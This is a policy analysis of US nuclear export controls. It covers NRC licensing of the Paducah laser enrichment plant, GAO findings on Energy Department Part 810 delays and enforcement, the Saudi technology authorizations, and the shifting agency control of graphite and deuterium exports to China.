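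The NRC issued that licence on November 30, 2026, after a 16-month review that finished two months early. The licence allows GLE to enrich uranium up to 8 percent. GLE plans to start with 200,000 metric tons of depleted uranium left over from a nearby government enrichment plant, according to WKMS's *Global Laser Enrichment granted license for first-of-its-kind uranium facility in Paducah* (2026). The company expects the plant to cost $1.76 billion and start production by 2030, but it has not made a final decision to invest.

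In local reporting, opponents mainly raised concerns about the environment and the openness of the process. A licensing board rejected hearing requests from the Kentucky Resources Council and a Paducah resident in July 2026 because neither had shown enough of a stake in the outcome, according to WKMS's *Ky. environmental group appealing petition to halt Global Laser Enrichment licensing process* (2026). The NRC had also planned an uncontested hearing, which goes ahead even when no opponent takes part. In August, the commissioners cancelled that hearing in *Global Laser Enrichment, LLC (Paducah Laser Enrichment Facility)* (2026), reopened the contested case that the board had closed, and counted that case as the hearing required by law. The cancellation removed one public occasion for the commission to ask its staff about proliferation.

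The NRC seems to be weighing proliferation much as it did in 2012. According to World Nuclear News, the licence confirms that GLE met the requirements for safety, security, safeguards and environmental protection. Those requirements cover theft and diversion, but the article mentions no separate assessment of whether other countries might copy the plant. That question is more pressing now because GLE has completed a large-scale demonstration of the process. If the 1999 assessment relied on SILEX failing commercially, the demonstration further weakens its reasoning.

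The commission has also become more openly supportive of the technology. In 2013 it said that it neither encouraged nor discouraged any particular technology. When it licensed Paducah, Chairman Ho Nieh called a stronger American fuel cycle "essential to our national security" and spoke of enabling "innovative fuel cycle technologies". In 2011 a critic had accused the NRC of a double standard because its environmental reviews discussed the national security benefits of a plant but not the risks. The NRC dismissed the complaint as outside the scope of the petition. Nieh's statement makes the complaint harder to dismiss, although it was not a legal ground for the licence.

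### A gap between the agencies

Much of this division of work is reasonable, because the NRC knows how to secure an enrichment plant, while the State Department and intelligence agencies know more about what other governments might do with the technology. The NRC was right not to rely on applicants to judge the proliferation risk.

But the law did not require anyone to make the judgment when GLE was ready to build. State must give the NRC a judgment on reactor exports, but not on domestic enrichment plants. It had to assess SILEX in 1999 only because the technology was coming from Australia. If an American company had invented it, the company would have had to report it to the Energy Department or apply for a patent, and Energy would have decided what to classify. The NRC was confident that this process would deal with the proliferation risks too, but deciding what to keep secret is a different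 task from predicting whether other countries will develop their own version.

Officials may have discussed the risk privately, but the NRC left the question to the executive branch without making sure that anyone had studied it properly, as it had with the safety of the Philippine reactor. A better rule than the one the APS proposed would require the State Department to give the NRC an up-to-date assessment before the commission licenses a new kind of enrichment or reprocessing plant. The department could publish its conclusion and keep the intelligence classified. Under this rule, it might well have supported both GLE plants, given the argument about losing control of the technology, but it would have had to reconsider its 1999 assessment first.

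## Technology approvals at the Energy Department: delay, unclear scope and enforcement

When an American company wants to share reactor know-how with foreigners, the Secretary of Energy must find that the transfer will not be "inimical to the interest of the United States", unless a general authorization already covers it. By contrast, the law did not require anyone to judge whether the laser plant in North Carolina might help other countries to enrich uranium.

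Between 2008 and 2013, the Energy Department typically took about ten months to approve a nuclear technology export. Companies were often unsure whether they needed permission, and the department had never taken formal action against anyone who broke the rules. The Government Accountability Office reported these problems in October 2014, after examining 89 specific authorizations from those six years.

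### The path of an application

The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), which runs the Part 810 process for the Energy Department, begins with its own analysis. It consults the department's national laboratories, its Office of Nuclear Energy and its lawyers. They consider, among other things, whether the buyer's country has a 123 agreement and accepts full-scope safeguards.

NNSA then sends the application to four agencies. State must concur before the transfer can go ahead. Energy must also consult the NRC, Commerce and Defense but does not need their agreement.

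In the last stage, Energy's lawyers and its Office of Nuclear Energy review the application again, and NNSA sends a recommendation to the Secretary. NNSA is supposed to do this within thirty days of hearing from the other agencies, or sixty if they disagree. The Secretary then decides, and the Atomic Energy Act does not allow anyone else to make the decision. GAO recorded how long each stage took:

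| Stage | Who acts | Target | Median | Longest | Took over 30 days |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Initial review | NNSA, with Energy's experts and lawyers | 30 days | 71 days | 1,035 days | 80 of 89 |
| Interagency review | State concurs; the NRC, Commerce and Defense advise | 30 days | 105 days | 810 days | 85 of 89 |
| Final review | Energy and NNSA staff recommend; the Secretary decides | None | 125 days | 921 days | 86 of 89 |

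The three medians add up to 301 days, though the median for the whole process could differ somewhat. The first figure includes some delay caused by applicants, because the department counted from the date on the application even if it later had to ask for missing information.

The department denied no applications in those years, but some still ended without approval. GAO's *U.S.-Saudi Nuclear Cooperation* (2020) describes an application for Saudi Arabia, filed in 2013, that the department returned without approval in 2016. The Saudi government had not responded to State's request for assurances about how it would use the technology. The 2014 audit measured only applications the Secretary had approved, so it left out cases like this one.

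### Waiting for foreign governments

Before it concurs, State asks the importing country's government to promise that it will use the technology only for peaceful purposes and will not pass it on without American consent. Neither the Atomic Energy Act nor Part 810 requires these assurances, but State will not concur without them, and Energy officials told GAO that no Secretary would sign an authorization if State could not get them.

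In April 2009 NNSA asked the other agencies about sending a computer program to a Chinese university for teaching and research. State concurred in January 2011, about two weeks after it received the Chinese government's assurance. Officials said the interagency review took 645 days because of the wait for that assurance.

Deemed exports, in which a foreign national sees the technology inside the United States, give a rough idea of how much time these requests add. The employer gets a written promise from the worker, and State does not have to approach a foreign government. The median interagency review took 46 days for deemed exports and 126 days for other exports. The two groups may differ in other ways, so the requests may not account for the whole 80-day gap. Even for deemed exports, the agencies usually missed the thirty-day target.

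One way to reduce the wait is to standardize the wording of assurances. In 2010 the State Department agreed on standard wording with the United Arab Emirates so that the two governments would not have to negotiate each assurance separately. The Emirates accounted for 23 of the 89 authorizations, more than any other country.

Some of this delay came from a stricter policy. In a May 1986 audit, GAO criticised the Energy Department for approving transfers to countries of concern without promises from their governments about peaceful use. From 2008 to 2013, 70 of the 72 authorizations for exports other than deemed exports were conditional on such promises. The other two, both for China, relied on similar promises in China's 123 agreement.

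Some delays had more to do with foreign policy than with inefficiency. An application to send nuclear fuel specifications to Russia was in its final stage when Russian forces entered Georgia in August 2008. NNSA put the application on hold and did not ask the agencies for their views again until nuclear cooperation resumed in 2010. The process took 972 days, but for much of that time the government did not want to approve the export.

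### Delays inside the government

When GAO compared Part 810 with other agencies' export controls, NNSA objected that its process depended on foreign governments it could not control. This is a fair explanation for part of the time spent in the interagency stage. But foreign assurances do not delay the initial and final reviews, which account for 196 of the 301 days.

How long a review takes depends partly on how much work the application needs. NNSA finished its initial review of an application to help the Emirates' nuclear regulator in 29 days because it had just analysed a nearly identical one. It took 186 days to review an application to send the United Kingdom technology for making mixed-oxide fuel, which contains plutonium. That technology is sensitive wherever it goes, even to a country that already has nuclear weapons.

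In another case, the Defense Department caused a long delay. In August 2010 Defense agreed to an application on condition that the foreign nationals involved have limited access to information and facilities. NNSA held the application for ten months while Defense reconsidered. Defense dropped the conditions in October 2011, after looking at the workers' backgrounds and at an analysis by Energy's staff. The process took 824 days. Defense had only an advisory role under the law, so Energy could have gone ahead over its objection, but it chose to wait.

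Commerce treats an agency's failure to reply within thirty days as consent, but NNSA waited for every agency to reply, so one slow agency could delay an approval.

Delay seems to come more from the staff work before an application reaches the Secretary than from the rule that the Secretary must decide personally. One application, to share technology with Indian nationals at an American nuclear facility, spent 241 days in final review. Energy's lawyers had concerns about the paperwork, as they did with nine other applications. Once they were satisfied and NNSA sent its recommendation, the Secretary approved the application within two weeks. NNSA did not track when its recommendations were ready, but GAO could estimate the date for ten applications, and nine of them had missed the thirty-day target.

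Exporters told GAO that the delays cost them business. Chinese clients had advised one company not to bid for work that would need a specific authorization. An Indian engineer at an American nuclear plant could not do the full job without one. The authorization arrived fourteen months after the application, and the engineer had already left. These accounts come from people with an interest in looser rules, but the sums involved were large, with specific authorizations since 2009 covering transactions worth at least $13.6 billion.

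In May 2025 President Donald Trump signed an executive order on advanced reactors that also required the Energy Department to decide export applications faster. The department can speed up its own reviews, but that would not have brought China's assurance any sooner.

### Which know-how needs permission?

Many companies had trouble telling whether Part 810 applied to them. The rule defined a nuclear reactor as an apparatus for sustaining a fission chain reaction. The Nuclear Energy Institute, an industry group, pointed out that such a reactor has thousands of parts, only some of which, such as the pressure vessel, have anything to do with producing special nuclear material. The NRC's export rules included a list of reactor components, and exporters asked the Energy Department for a similar list.

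Marketing was also difficult. A customer may want a design's details and price before signing a contract. These details are often too general to help anyone make plutonium, but they may still need authorization if they are not public. One company told GAO that it had waited two years for permission to disclose information for marketing. The Energy Department declined to exempt particular marketing activities, saying that the rule depended on the data and not on the purpose of sharing it. This principle is sensible, since a company could use a detailed reactor drawing to win a customer, but it does not tell the company which data are detailed enough to need authorization.

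Companies could take questions to NNSA, which received about two letters and more than ten telephone calls a week. Its officials did not record all the questions or their answers, although they were supposed to under the department's procedures. Exporters generally found the staff helpful, but some doubted that two companies with the same question would get the same answer. One university's export officer thought a definition from the department had been "made up on the spot".

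A company representative said it might be safer not to ask NNSA about a transfer, because NNSA might tell the company to wait for a specific authorization. If the company went ahead without asking and NNSA later objected, the company could argue that nothing in the regulation had clearly forbidden the transfer.

NNSA told GAO that it could not always give consistent guidance because new situations required "creative solutions." But keeping a record of its answers would not have prevented it from answering new questions differently, and would have helped the department see which parts of the rule people kept asking about.

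The department had similar trouble with sensitive nuclear technology, a category that Congress created in 1978 for non-public information important to enrichment, reprocessing or heavy-water plants. The 1986 audit found that Energy had no regulation for this category until 1983. For eight of eleven earlier projects involving such plants, Energy had not documented whether they included sensitive technology. Three of the eight were exports of lasers for enrichment research in France and West Germany, although another agency had warned in 1979 that such exports were generally considered a mistake.

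After 1983 the department did check whether information was sensitive, but it sometimes used the wrong test. It decided that some reprocessing information was not sensitive because it was going to the United Kingdom, which already knew how to reprocess fuel. Under the 1978 Act, sensitivity depended on how important the information was to a plant, regardless of who received it. GAO asked Energy to write clear criteria, but *Nuclear Proliferation* (1986), GAO's follow-up on the audit's recommendations, notes that Energy preferred to keep deciding case by case.

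### The 2015 rule

The Energy Department published a new version of Part 810 in February 2015, after more than three years of work. GAO had recommended changes in 2010, when it found that the list of countries needing specific authorization was out of date. The list still included Kazakhstan, Ukraine and the United Arab Emirates, although all three had 123 agreements. According to GAO, the new rule clarified which activities and technologies it covered, and the department wrote guidance for exporters.

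The old rule listed 77 countries for which exporters needed specific authorization. The new rule lists the destinations that qualify for general authorization, so exporters now need specific authorization for any unlisted country. The department's guidance refers exporters to the NRC's lists of reactor components, which is close to what the industry had asked for.

The rule also made it easier for American nuclear plants to employ people from countries not on the list. An Indian or Chinese engineer employed by an American company can now work without the Secretary's approval, under the general authorization for people with unescorted access to NRC-licensed plants. Under this rule, the Indian engineer who left after fourteen months might have been able to start the full job as soon as the plant cleared them.

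Under the NRC's rules, the company that runs the plant decides who may enter its protected areas without an escort. It checks a person's identity, employment, credit and criminal history, and arranges a psychological assessment. The Energy Department therefore relies on a decision that a private company makes under another agency's supervision.

This is a reasonable way to avoid duplicate work, but the two agencies worry about different risks. The NRC wants to keep out people who might sabotage a plant or steal material. Energy also wants to stop workers from taking reactor know-how back to their home countries, which someone could do after years of reliable work. These workers must sign a confidentiality agreement that addresses this risk, but it would be hard to enforce once they had left the United States.

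Energy gave up some control in exchange for speed. Almost all of its earlier authorizations for foreign workers required the employer to get approval before changing a worker's duties, and some barred access to sensitive technology or software code. But Energy denied no applications between 2008 and 2013, so the old reviews had mostly set conditions on workers it was going to approve anyway. Relying on the plant's clearance probably lost little security. However, if the NRC relaxed its standards for access, it would also relax Energy's control over know-how, unless Energy changed its own rule.

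### Monitoring and penalties

Once the Secretary approves a transfer, NNSA monitors it mainly by reading the exporter's reports. In 2014 it told GAO that it analysed fewer than one in ten reports in depth, checking whether the people and activities matched the authorization. It had no procedure for choosing which reports to analyse this way. Two employees worked full-time on Part 810 authorizations, and six more worked on them alongside other duties. Staffing had not grown over six years, although the number of authorizations had.

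From 2008 to 2013, companies told NNSA about at least eleven violations of Part 810, mostly involving deemed exports to India or China. NNSA usually met with the company to discuss what had gone wrong. It had never revoked an authorization because of a violation. During those years it referred no cases to the Justice Department, which knew of no Part 810 prosecutions in that period.

NNSA officials said that none of the violations they had found was wilful, and gave the example of an employee who left controlled documents where foreign colleagues could see them. A private conversation may be the right response to a mistake like that. But NNSA examined so few reports closely that it could not know how many serious violations it had missed.

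The department also had few enforcement options between talking to a violator and pursuing a criminal case. The Atomic Energy Act allows life imprisonment for someone who breaks the rules intending to injure the United States or help a foreign nation. The department's lawyers first told GAO that the department could impose civil penalties of up to $100,000 for lesser violations, but later said they were not sure, because the question had not come up before GAO asked. The NRC, State and Commerce could all impose civil penalties, published guidance on how they did so, and offered companies more lenient treatment for reporting their own violations.

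In 2013 the State Department stopped controlling some nuclear-related items that the Energy Department or the NRC also controlled. GAO pointed out that any items that moved from State to Energy went from an agency that could clearly fine violators to one that might not be able to.

The defence authorisation act for fiscal year 2019 gave the Energy Department clear authority to impose civil penalties under Part 810, and the department adopted procedures for using it in 2023. NNSA would still need to review more reports to find violations that companies do not disclose.

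### Fixed conditions or political judgment?

The 1986 audit dealt with the more basic problem of how the department decided what to approve. The NRC could not license a reactor export unless the buyer met the conditions in the statute. But Congress had told the Secretary to set any necessary standards for exports of know-how, and Energy had chosen six factors to weigh, none of which a country had to satisfy. Four concerned safeguards, treaties and agreements, and the rest included commercial and political considerations like those in the current rule.

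GAO reviewed the Energy Department's decisions from 1980 to 1985 on applications involving countries on the department's restricted list. The department had approved 47 applications, including 24 for China and 13 for South Africa, and denied 38. GAO concluded that political, economic and security interests had decided both the approvals and the denials.

South Africa shows how much approvals depended on foreign policy. In June 1985 the department refused to let 22 Americans work at South African power reactors, although international inspectors had access to the reactors. It had approved similar work less than two years before. The American government's attitude to South Africa had changed in that time, but neither the reactors nor the kind of work had become more dangerous.

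In 38 of the 44 approvals with complete files, the Energy Department had written that the export would support non-proliferation, for example by encouraging a country to accept full-scope safeguards or by helping the United States learn about its nuclear programme. GAO was therefore a little unfair to describe the approvals as resting largely on political and economic grounds "rather than nonproliferation". GAO could fairly say that the department often approved exports hoping that recipient countries would behave better, without requiring them to.

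Energy's approvals did not fit well with the NRC's decisions. Energy let an American company's foreign licensees supply main coolant pumps to East Germany. NRC officials said the pumps could not have gone there from the United States, because East Germany had no 123 agreement. State also refused to support exports that needed an NRC license to Argentina and Brazil while Energy was approving assistance to both. NRC officials said they had been told that Energy's approvals were less sensitive. They thought the know-how was just as significant, and that the real difference was that Energy did not publish its decisions.

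Energy Department officials replied that Congress would have written the NRC's conditions into the department's statute too if it had wanted them to apply. They had a good legal argument, because the general test, whether a transfer would harm American interests, leaves room for political judgment, and GAO accepted that political and economic factors were relevant. But GAO was right that the difference let foreign governments avoid the NRC's conditions by buying the knowledge to make parts that they could not import.

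Reviews by other agencies sometimes made up for the lack of fixed conditions. In 1981 the Spanish subsidiary of an American company applied to supply valves to a heavy-water plant in Argentina. Energy's staff believed the plant was under international safeguards and wanted to approve the application quickly so that a foreign competitor would not win the sale. According to an official at the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency (ACDA), which saw the application through the interagency Subgroup, a reviewer there noticed that the valves did not match that plant. They were for a smaller plant that inspectors could not visit, and Energy denied the application. An Energy official said the applicant had not made the destination clear. A stricter limit on review time might have let the mistake through.

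GAO first asked for objective standards in 1980 and asked again in 1986. The Energy Department refused both times, and Congress did not act on GAO's suggestion that it consider imposing them. The department did accept another recommendation. GAO's *DOE's Control Over Nuclear Technology Exports* (1986) summarises its May 15 testimony to a House subcommittee, in which it criticized several weaknesses, including the lack of public information on authorized exports. In December the department adopted a procedure for releasing information thirty days after the Secretary granted a specific authorization. Publication was an important check because the Secretary still had so much discretion.

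### Seven approvals for Saudi Arabia

That check did not work well in Saudi Arabia's case. The country invited bids for its first power reactor in October 2017, and American companies wanted to compete. Because Saudi Arabia had no 123 agreement with the United States, the companies could not yet export a reactor, but they could apply to share technology under Part 810. GAO reported that Secretary of Energy Rick Perry signed seven authorizations between December 2017 and February 2019.

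Members of Congress had reason to take an interest because Crown Prince Mohammed bin Salman had said in 2018 that Saudi Arabia would seek nuclear weapons if Iran got them. The United States and Saudi Arabia had also failed to agree on limits to enrichment and reprocessing, or on wider access for international inspectors.

The news first came out in the press, when the Daily Beast reported that Perry had granted six authorizations, according to Exchange Monitor. Perry told Congress about the approvals in late March 2019, as the Congressional Research Service's *Nuclear Cooperation* (2019) records. *Lawmakers concerned about Trump administration's authorization for 6 nuclear-related projects* (Finnegan 2019) reported that Perry confirmed six and that such approvals were often open to public review. A department statement that month, more than a year after the first approval, gave the number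 as seven.

By mid-April lawmakers had spent several months arguing with the administration over what the authorizations contained, according to Arms Control Wonk (2019). They had little formal power over the approvals, because Congress has time to review a 123 agreement before it takes effect but does not review Part 810 authorizations (Congressional Research Service, 2020). In 1980 both chambers could vote on the fuel for India because the NRC had refused it and the President had overruled the commission. Under Part 810 the NRC only gives advice, so an objection to the Saudi transfers would not have brought them before Congress.

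The approvals were not necessarily dangerous just because they were secret. Part 810 authorizations mostly cover unclassified technology such as reactor designs, training and fuel fabrication. State had to concur in each of the seven, and its usual policy was to require assurances from the buyer's government first. The department had returned the earlier Saudi application because it lacked those assurances, so it presumably obtained them this time. But members of Congress could not easily judge this without seeing the authorizations.

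Senators Robert Menendez and Marco Rubio asked GAO to investigate the talks on a 123 agreement with Saudi Arabia. The law puts State in charge of such negotiations, with technical help from Energy. GAO found eight occasions when American and Saudi officials discussed nuclear cooperation and five more when they may have, including several meetings between Perry and Saudi officials. For most of the contacts that Energy led, GAO could not tell whether State had authorised or even known about them.

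Officials from both departments said that State led negotiations "by definition", so a meeting without State was not a negotiation. That reading of the statute may be correct, but it would let Energy discuss the substance of an agreement without State as long as nobody called the discussion a negotiation. In September 2019 Perry wrote to his Saudi counterpart about the conditions for nuclear cooperation. Neither department would tell GAO whether State had approved the letter.

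The law also requires the President to keep two congressional committees "fully and currently informed" about such talks. Committee staff told GAO that they had learned of developments from the press and industry, and that holding up nominations was sometimes the only way to get information. Officials told one staff member that they had no duty to report because there were no negotiations. At a hearing in September 2019, a State Department official said he could not give details because negotiations were under way. One former staff member thought earlier administrations had not been very open either, but many others remembered regular briefings.

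GAO's evidence on these points is incomplete, mainly because State, Energy and the National Security Council would not answer many of its questions. Energy did give GAO information about the Part 810 applications, so GAO could count the authorizations more easily than it could find out who had discussed what with the Saudis.

The Saudi case also revived a problem that was part of the reason Congress broke up the Atomic Energy Commission, which both promoted and regulated nuclear power. In April 2018, between the first and last Saudi approvals, the Energy Department helped to organise a trade mission to promote American nuclear companies in Saudi Arabia while it was also deciding which technology those companies could share there. The main legal check on this conflict was the State Department's power to withhold its consent, but State was also trying to reach an agreement with the Saudis.

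Poor records have made it harder to judge how well this system serves either trade or security. In 2010 GAO tried to measure the exports that 123 agreements had made possible. No agency systematically tracked them, and the figures from Commerce, Energy, State and the NRC had gaps, so GAO had to use United Nations trade statistics. These suggested that the American share of world exports of uranium and plutonium had fallen from 29 to 10 percent between 1994 and 2008. In 2015 Commerce reported that the agencies had found no practical way to collect better data from their existing systems, and that companies regarded the missing information as proprietary.

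After the Saudi investigation, GAO recommended that State give the two committees regular briefings on nuclear negotiations and initiatives. It also suggested that Congress set a schedule for the briefings in law. State agreed and said it was already holding briefings, but it would not tell GAO what they had covered.

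## Graphite, deuterium and China: moving the boundary between agencies

Whether Part 810 covers a reactor drawing depends on what the drawing contains, not on why the exporter is sharing it. For graphite and deuterium, the agency in charge depends on how the material will be used. The NRC licenses exports for use in a nuclear reactor, and Commerce controls exports for any other use. The NRC also controlled exports for non-nuclear uses until it gave up that control for graphite in 2005 and for deuterium in 2021.

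### What the materials are for

Graphite and deuterium can both serve as moderators, which slow the neutrons released by fission so that they are more likely to split other uranium atoms. Ordinary water does this too, but it absorbs so many neutrons that the reactor needs enriched uranium. A reactor moderated by graphite or heavy water (water made with deuterium, a heavier form of hydrogen) can run on natural uranium, so a country can make plutonium without first building an enrichment plant. India made the plutonium for its 1974 nuclear test this way.

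Graphite must be very pure to work in a reactor, because boron and some other impurities absorb neutrons. The NRC defines nuclear-grade graphite as having less than five parts per million of boron or its equivalent. Its definition of deuterium is much broader and covers any compound with more than one deuterium atom for every 5,000 hydrogen atoms, a ratio only slightly higher than in natural water.

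Industry also uses graphite in furnace electrodes and many other products. Deuterium goes into solvents, medicines, lamps and tracers for medical studies. Chip makers treat silicon with deuterium gas to make transistors last longer, and optical fibre makers use it to keep the glass from absorbing light as it ages.

### How the NRC gave up part of its authority

Section 109 of the Atomic Energy Act lets the NRC control substances that it considers "especially relevant from the standpoint of export control" because of their significance for nuclear explosives. The commission can therefore give up authority over a substance without a new law, by changing its judgment after consulting State, Energy and Commerce.

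By 2004 almost all graphite being manufactured was pure enough to count as nuclear grade, according to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Export and Import of Nuclear Equipment and Material*, and most American exports went to non-nuclear industries. Other supplier countries controlled graphite only when the buyer wanted it for a reactor. The NRC knew of no case in which graphite exported under its authority had been diverted to weapons work. It signed its rule in October 2004 but did not publish it until July 21, 2005, when Commerce's Bureau of Industry and Security published its matching rule, *Exports of Nuclear Grade Graphite*.

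The NRC tightened its control over the graphite it kept. It abolished the general licence, so every export for a reactor now needs a specific licence. It also dropped the minimum density from its definition to cover the graphite powder that coats fuel in some reactor designs. Commerce kept the minimum density for other uses, so it controls pure graphite below that density much less strictly. The Department of Energy's *HRP Training Aid Graphite* also lists composites containing graphite for rockets and missiles under the rules of a third agency, State.

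The change for deuterium seems to have taken longer. The docket number of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Updates on the Export of Deuterium* (2021) dates from 2014, but the rule took effect on December 6, 2021, the same day as Commerce's companion rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Control of Deuterium* (2021). The NRC gave much the same reasons as for graphite, and added that non-nuclear exports had grown steadily for ten years and that more and more companies needed specific licences because their orders exceeded the limits of the general licence. The NRC still controls exports of plants that produce heavy water.

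The growth of the market was a good reason for the change, since a nuclear regulator has little to add to a sale of laboratory solvents. The lack of known diversions was a weaker reason, because the NRC has controlled deuterium exports only since 1978. Its record therefore leaves out the American heavy water that India had probably used in the reactor that made the plutonium for its 1974 nuclear test. A clean record under NRC licensing also doesn't prove that the licensing was unnecessary.

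### One shipment, two buyers

Suppose an American supplier sells 100 kilograms of heavy water to South Korea, which has both chip makers and heavy-water reactors. A chip maker would extract deuterium gas from the water, while a reactor operator would use the water as a moderator. An optical fibre maker would come under the same rules as the chip maker.

Before December 2021, the supplier needed a specific licence from the NRC for either buyer, because the general licence covered at most 50 kilograms of heavy water per shipment. The supplier still needs that licence to sell to the reactor operator, and the executive branch must review the application. But Commerce now controls the sale to the chip maker, and it requires a licence only for destinations under its "NP 2" controls. South Korea is not one of them, so the supplier can normally ship the heavy water to the chip maker without applying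 for a licence.

The result is different for China, which Commerce added to the NP 2 destinations in August 2023:

| Buyer of 100 kg of heavy water | Before December 2021 | December 2021 to August 2023 | Since August 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| South Korean chip maker | NRC specific licence | Usually no licence | Usually no licence |
| South Korean reactor operator | NRC specific licence | NRC specific licence | NRC specific licence |
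| Chinese chip maker | NRC specific licence | Usually no licence | Commerce licence |
| Chinese reactor operator | NRC specific licence | NRC specific licence | NRC specific licence |

The supplier decides which row applies, mostly from what the buyer tells it.

### If the declared use is false

If the supplier knows that the chip maker will pass the heavy water to a reactor, the supplier needs an NRC licence. Shipping without one breaks Part 110, and the NRC can impose civil penalties. The case is less clear if the buyer has deceived the supplier, because the rule covers deuterium "intended for use in a nuclear reactor" but does not specify whose intention counts.

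Commerce's rules also require a licence for any item if the exporter has "knowledge" that a buyer in a country such as China will use it in nuclear explosives or the nuclear fuel cycle. Commerce defines knowledge to include awareness of a high probability, so an exporter cannot safely ignore obvious warning signs. But the rule does little to stop a buyer who lies convincingly about the intended use.

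The NRC would probably not discover the lie, because it would never receive an application. Commerce would be more likely to discover it if the sale needed a Commerce licence, since it could investigate the buyer and refer the application to other agencies. In the South Korean case, neither agency would receive an application before the heavy water left the country.

In its graphite rule, the NRC argued that national authorities or "the international community" would probably discover any diversion, and it made a similar argument about deuterium. This is fairly reassuring in the case of South Korea, which accepts full-scope safeguards, but less so in the case of China, which the Non-Proliferation Treaty recognises as a nuclear-weapon state and which does not have to accept them.

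A buyer could also use small orders from several suppliers to build up the tonnes of heavy water that a natural-uranium reactor needs. The NRC's general licence used to limit total exports of heavy water to 1,000 kilograms a year for most countries, and exporters had to report their shipments. Since 2021 the limit and the reporting requirement have applied only to deuterium for reactors. Exporters still file shipping records with the government, so officials could add up sales for other uses, but neither the NRC's rule nor Commerce's requires anyone to do so.

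### The 2018 policy on China

On October 11, 2018, the Energy Department announced a stricter policy on nuclear exports to China. The policy followed a review led by the National Security Council, the President's forum for coordinating security policy. The department's *DOE Announces Measures to Prevent China's Illegal Diversion of U.S. Civil Nuclear* (2018) lists the other participants as Commerce, Defense, State, the NRC, the FBI and the intelligence agencies.

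Officials worried that China would use civilian reactor technology in submarines or in floating power plants in the South China Sea, according to the Congressional Research Service's *New U.S. Policy Regarding Nuclear Exports to China* (2018). In 2016 the US government indicted China General Nuclear (CGN), a state-owned power company, for conspiring to obtain American nuclear know-how without authorization. A 2015 law gave the intelligence agencies a formal role in reviewing Part 810 applications, and one official said this had produced new information about the risks. By late 2018 nearly thirty Part 810 requests for China were on hold.

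The Department of Energy's *U.S. Policy Framework on Civil Nuclear Cooperation with China* covers both Energy's authorizations and the NRC's licences. It gives officials a starting point for each kind of application, which they can depart from if the facts justify it:

| Export | Presumption of approval | Presumption of denial |
|---|---|---|
| Technology (Energy) | Extensions for technology transferred before 2018; operational safety; know-how needed to sell commercially available items | Small light-water reactors; advanced reactors that do not use ordinary water; most other new technology |
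| Equipment (NRC) | Continuing reactor projects; some small and advanced reactors, if the buyer learns only how to install and run them | Equipment for direct competitors of American designs, such as China's Hualong One reactor |
| Nuclear material (NRC) | Most applications | None, apart from CGN |
| Anything for CGN | None | All applications |

A Chinese utility might therefore be able to buy a small reactor but not the know-how to design one. This distinction makes sense if the main fear is copying, although engineers can also learn much by taking equipment apart.

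The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *U.S. Policy Framework on Civil Nuclear Cooperation with China* describes the presumptions as executive branch recommendations and says the NRC evaluates them as an independent agency. The NRC is freer to depart from a presumption of approval than from one of denial, because it must refuse any licence that the executive branch does not recommend. Under the policy, the executive branch can now recommend against an export that would help a Chinese competitor, so commercial rivalry also becomes a factor in the NRC's licensing.

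The policy left a gap for CGN. Commerce restricted exports to the company in August 2019 by putting it on the Entity List, its list of foreign organisations to which exports need special licences. But until September 2021, exporters could still send CGN small amounts of nuclear material under the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's (NRC's) general licences, which required no application that officials could deny. On the executive branch's recommendation, the NRC suspended those licences for exports to CGN in its *Order Suspending General License Authority To Export Radioactive Material and Deuterium* (2021).

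The 2018 policy still appears to be in force. The NRC last updated its page on October 2, 2025, and kept both the presumptions and the suspension for CGN.

### August 2023

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission extended the restriction to the rest of China on August 8, 2023. Its *Order Suspending General License Authority to Export Special Nuclear Material, Source Material* (2023) suspended the general licences for special nuclear material, source material (mainly natural uranium and thorium) and deuterium for reactors. Exporters now have to apply for a specific licence even for a few kilograms of heavy water.

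The executive branch had asked for this. The order does not name the department that made the request, but Part 110 defines the executive branch as State, Energy, Defense and Commerce. Krauland and Hayes (2023), in *U.S. Government Revises Export Controls Regarding Commercial Nuclear Commerce with China*, noted that the NRC gave little explanation. The order, signed by an office director, attributes the national-security judgment to the executive branch and contains no separate finding by the commission.

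Commerce's rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Expansion of Nuclear Nonproliferation Controls on the People's Republic of China* (2023), took effect three days later and extended the NP 2 controls to China and Macau. These controls cover graphite and deuterium for non-nuclear uses, depleted uranium, generators and other equipment for nuclear plants, and some related software and technology. Commerce cited the growth of China's nuclear arsenal and China's policy of using civilian technology for military purposes. It also mentioned the NRC's forthcoming order. The Federal Register published the rule and the order on August 14.

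Neither agency banned the exports. Under the 2018 policy, the executive branch still presumes it will approve nuclear material for Chinese buyers other than CGN, so the NRC's order mainly lets officials see each sale in advance. Commerce also wanted to monitor whether buyers used the goods peacefully, though it presumes denial for items that would contribute materially to weapons systems.

The Energy Department announced no matching change to Part 810, as Krauland and Hayes pointed out. It didn't need one, because technology for China already required a specific authorization. Except for exports to CGN, the NRC also left in place its general licence for byproduct material, which includes radioactive sources for medicine and industry. This was probably deliberate, since the executive branch had not asked the NRC to suspend that licence. The executive branch had been stricter with Russia in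 2022, when the NRC suspended the byproduct licence as well.

Commerce had just closed a more important gap. When the NRC transferred control of deuterium for non-nuclear use to Commerce in 2021, it relied partly on Commerce's controls on destinations of concern, but those controls did not cover China. For twenty months a Chinese chip maker could usually buy any amount of deuterium without a licence, although larger orders had previously needed the NRC's approval. The agencies published the transfer, which loosened controls on China, only five days after the order against CGN had tightened them. The gap for graphite may have existed since 2005. Officials may have thought the risk was small, but neither deuterium rule mentions China.

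### Why the agencies moved together

A shared definition made it much easier to transfer control of graphite and deuterium exports between the agencies. Both agencies adopted the test that other supplier countries already used, which was whether the buyer wanted the material for a reactor. They also published their rules on the same day, so exporters always knew which agency to ask. Exporters had no reason to object, because most would need fewer licences.

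The government restricted nuclear trade with China despite the commercial impact, so low commercial resistance cannot explain the restrictions. In 2018 Dan Lipman of the Nuclear Energy Institute (NEI) called the concerns legitimate but the commercial impact "clearly significant", according to NEI's *DOE Announces Restrictions on Commercial Nuclear Trade with China*. Commerce estimated that its 2023 rule would add 588 hours of paperwork a year. At about half an hour per application, that implies roughly 1,200 more applications a year, compared with the twenty Commerce had expected from the deuterium transfer.

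Executive direction is the better explanation. The National Security Council led the 2018 review, and the NRC suspended its general licences for CGN, Russia and China only after the executive branch recommended it or judged it necessary. The White House announced the suspension for Russia on May 8, 2022, nine days before the NRC's order appeared in the Federal Register, according to *North American Member News May 2022* (Supko 2022).

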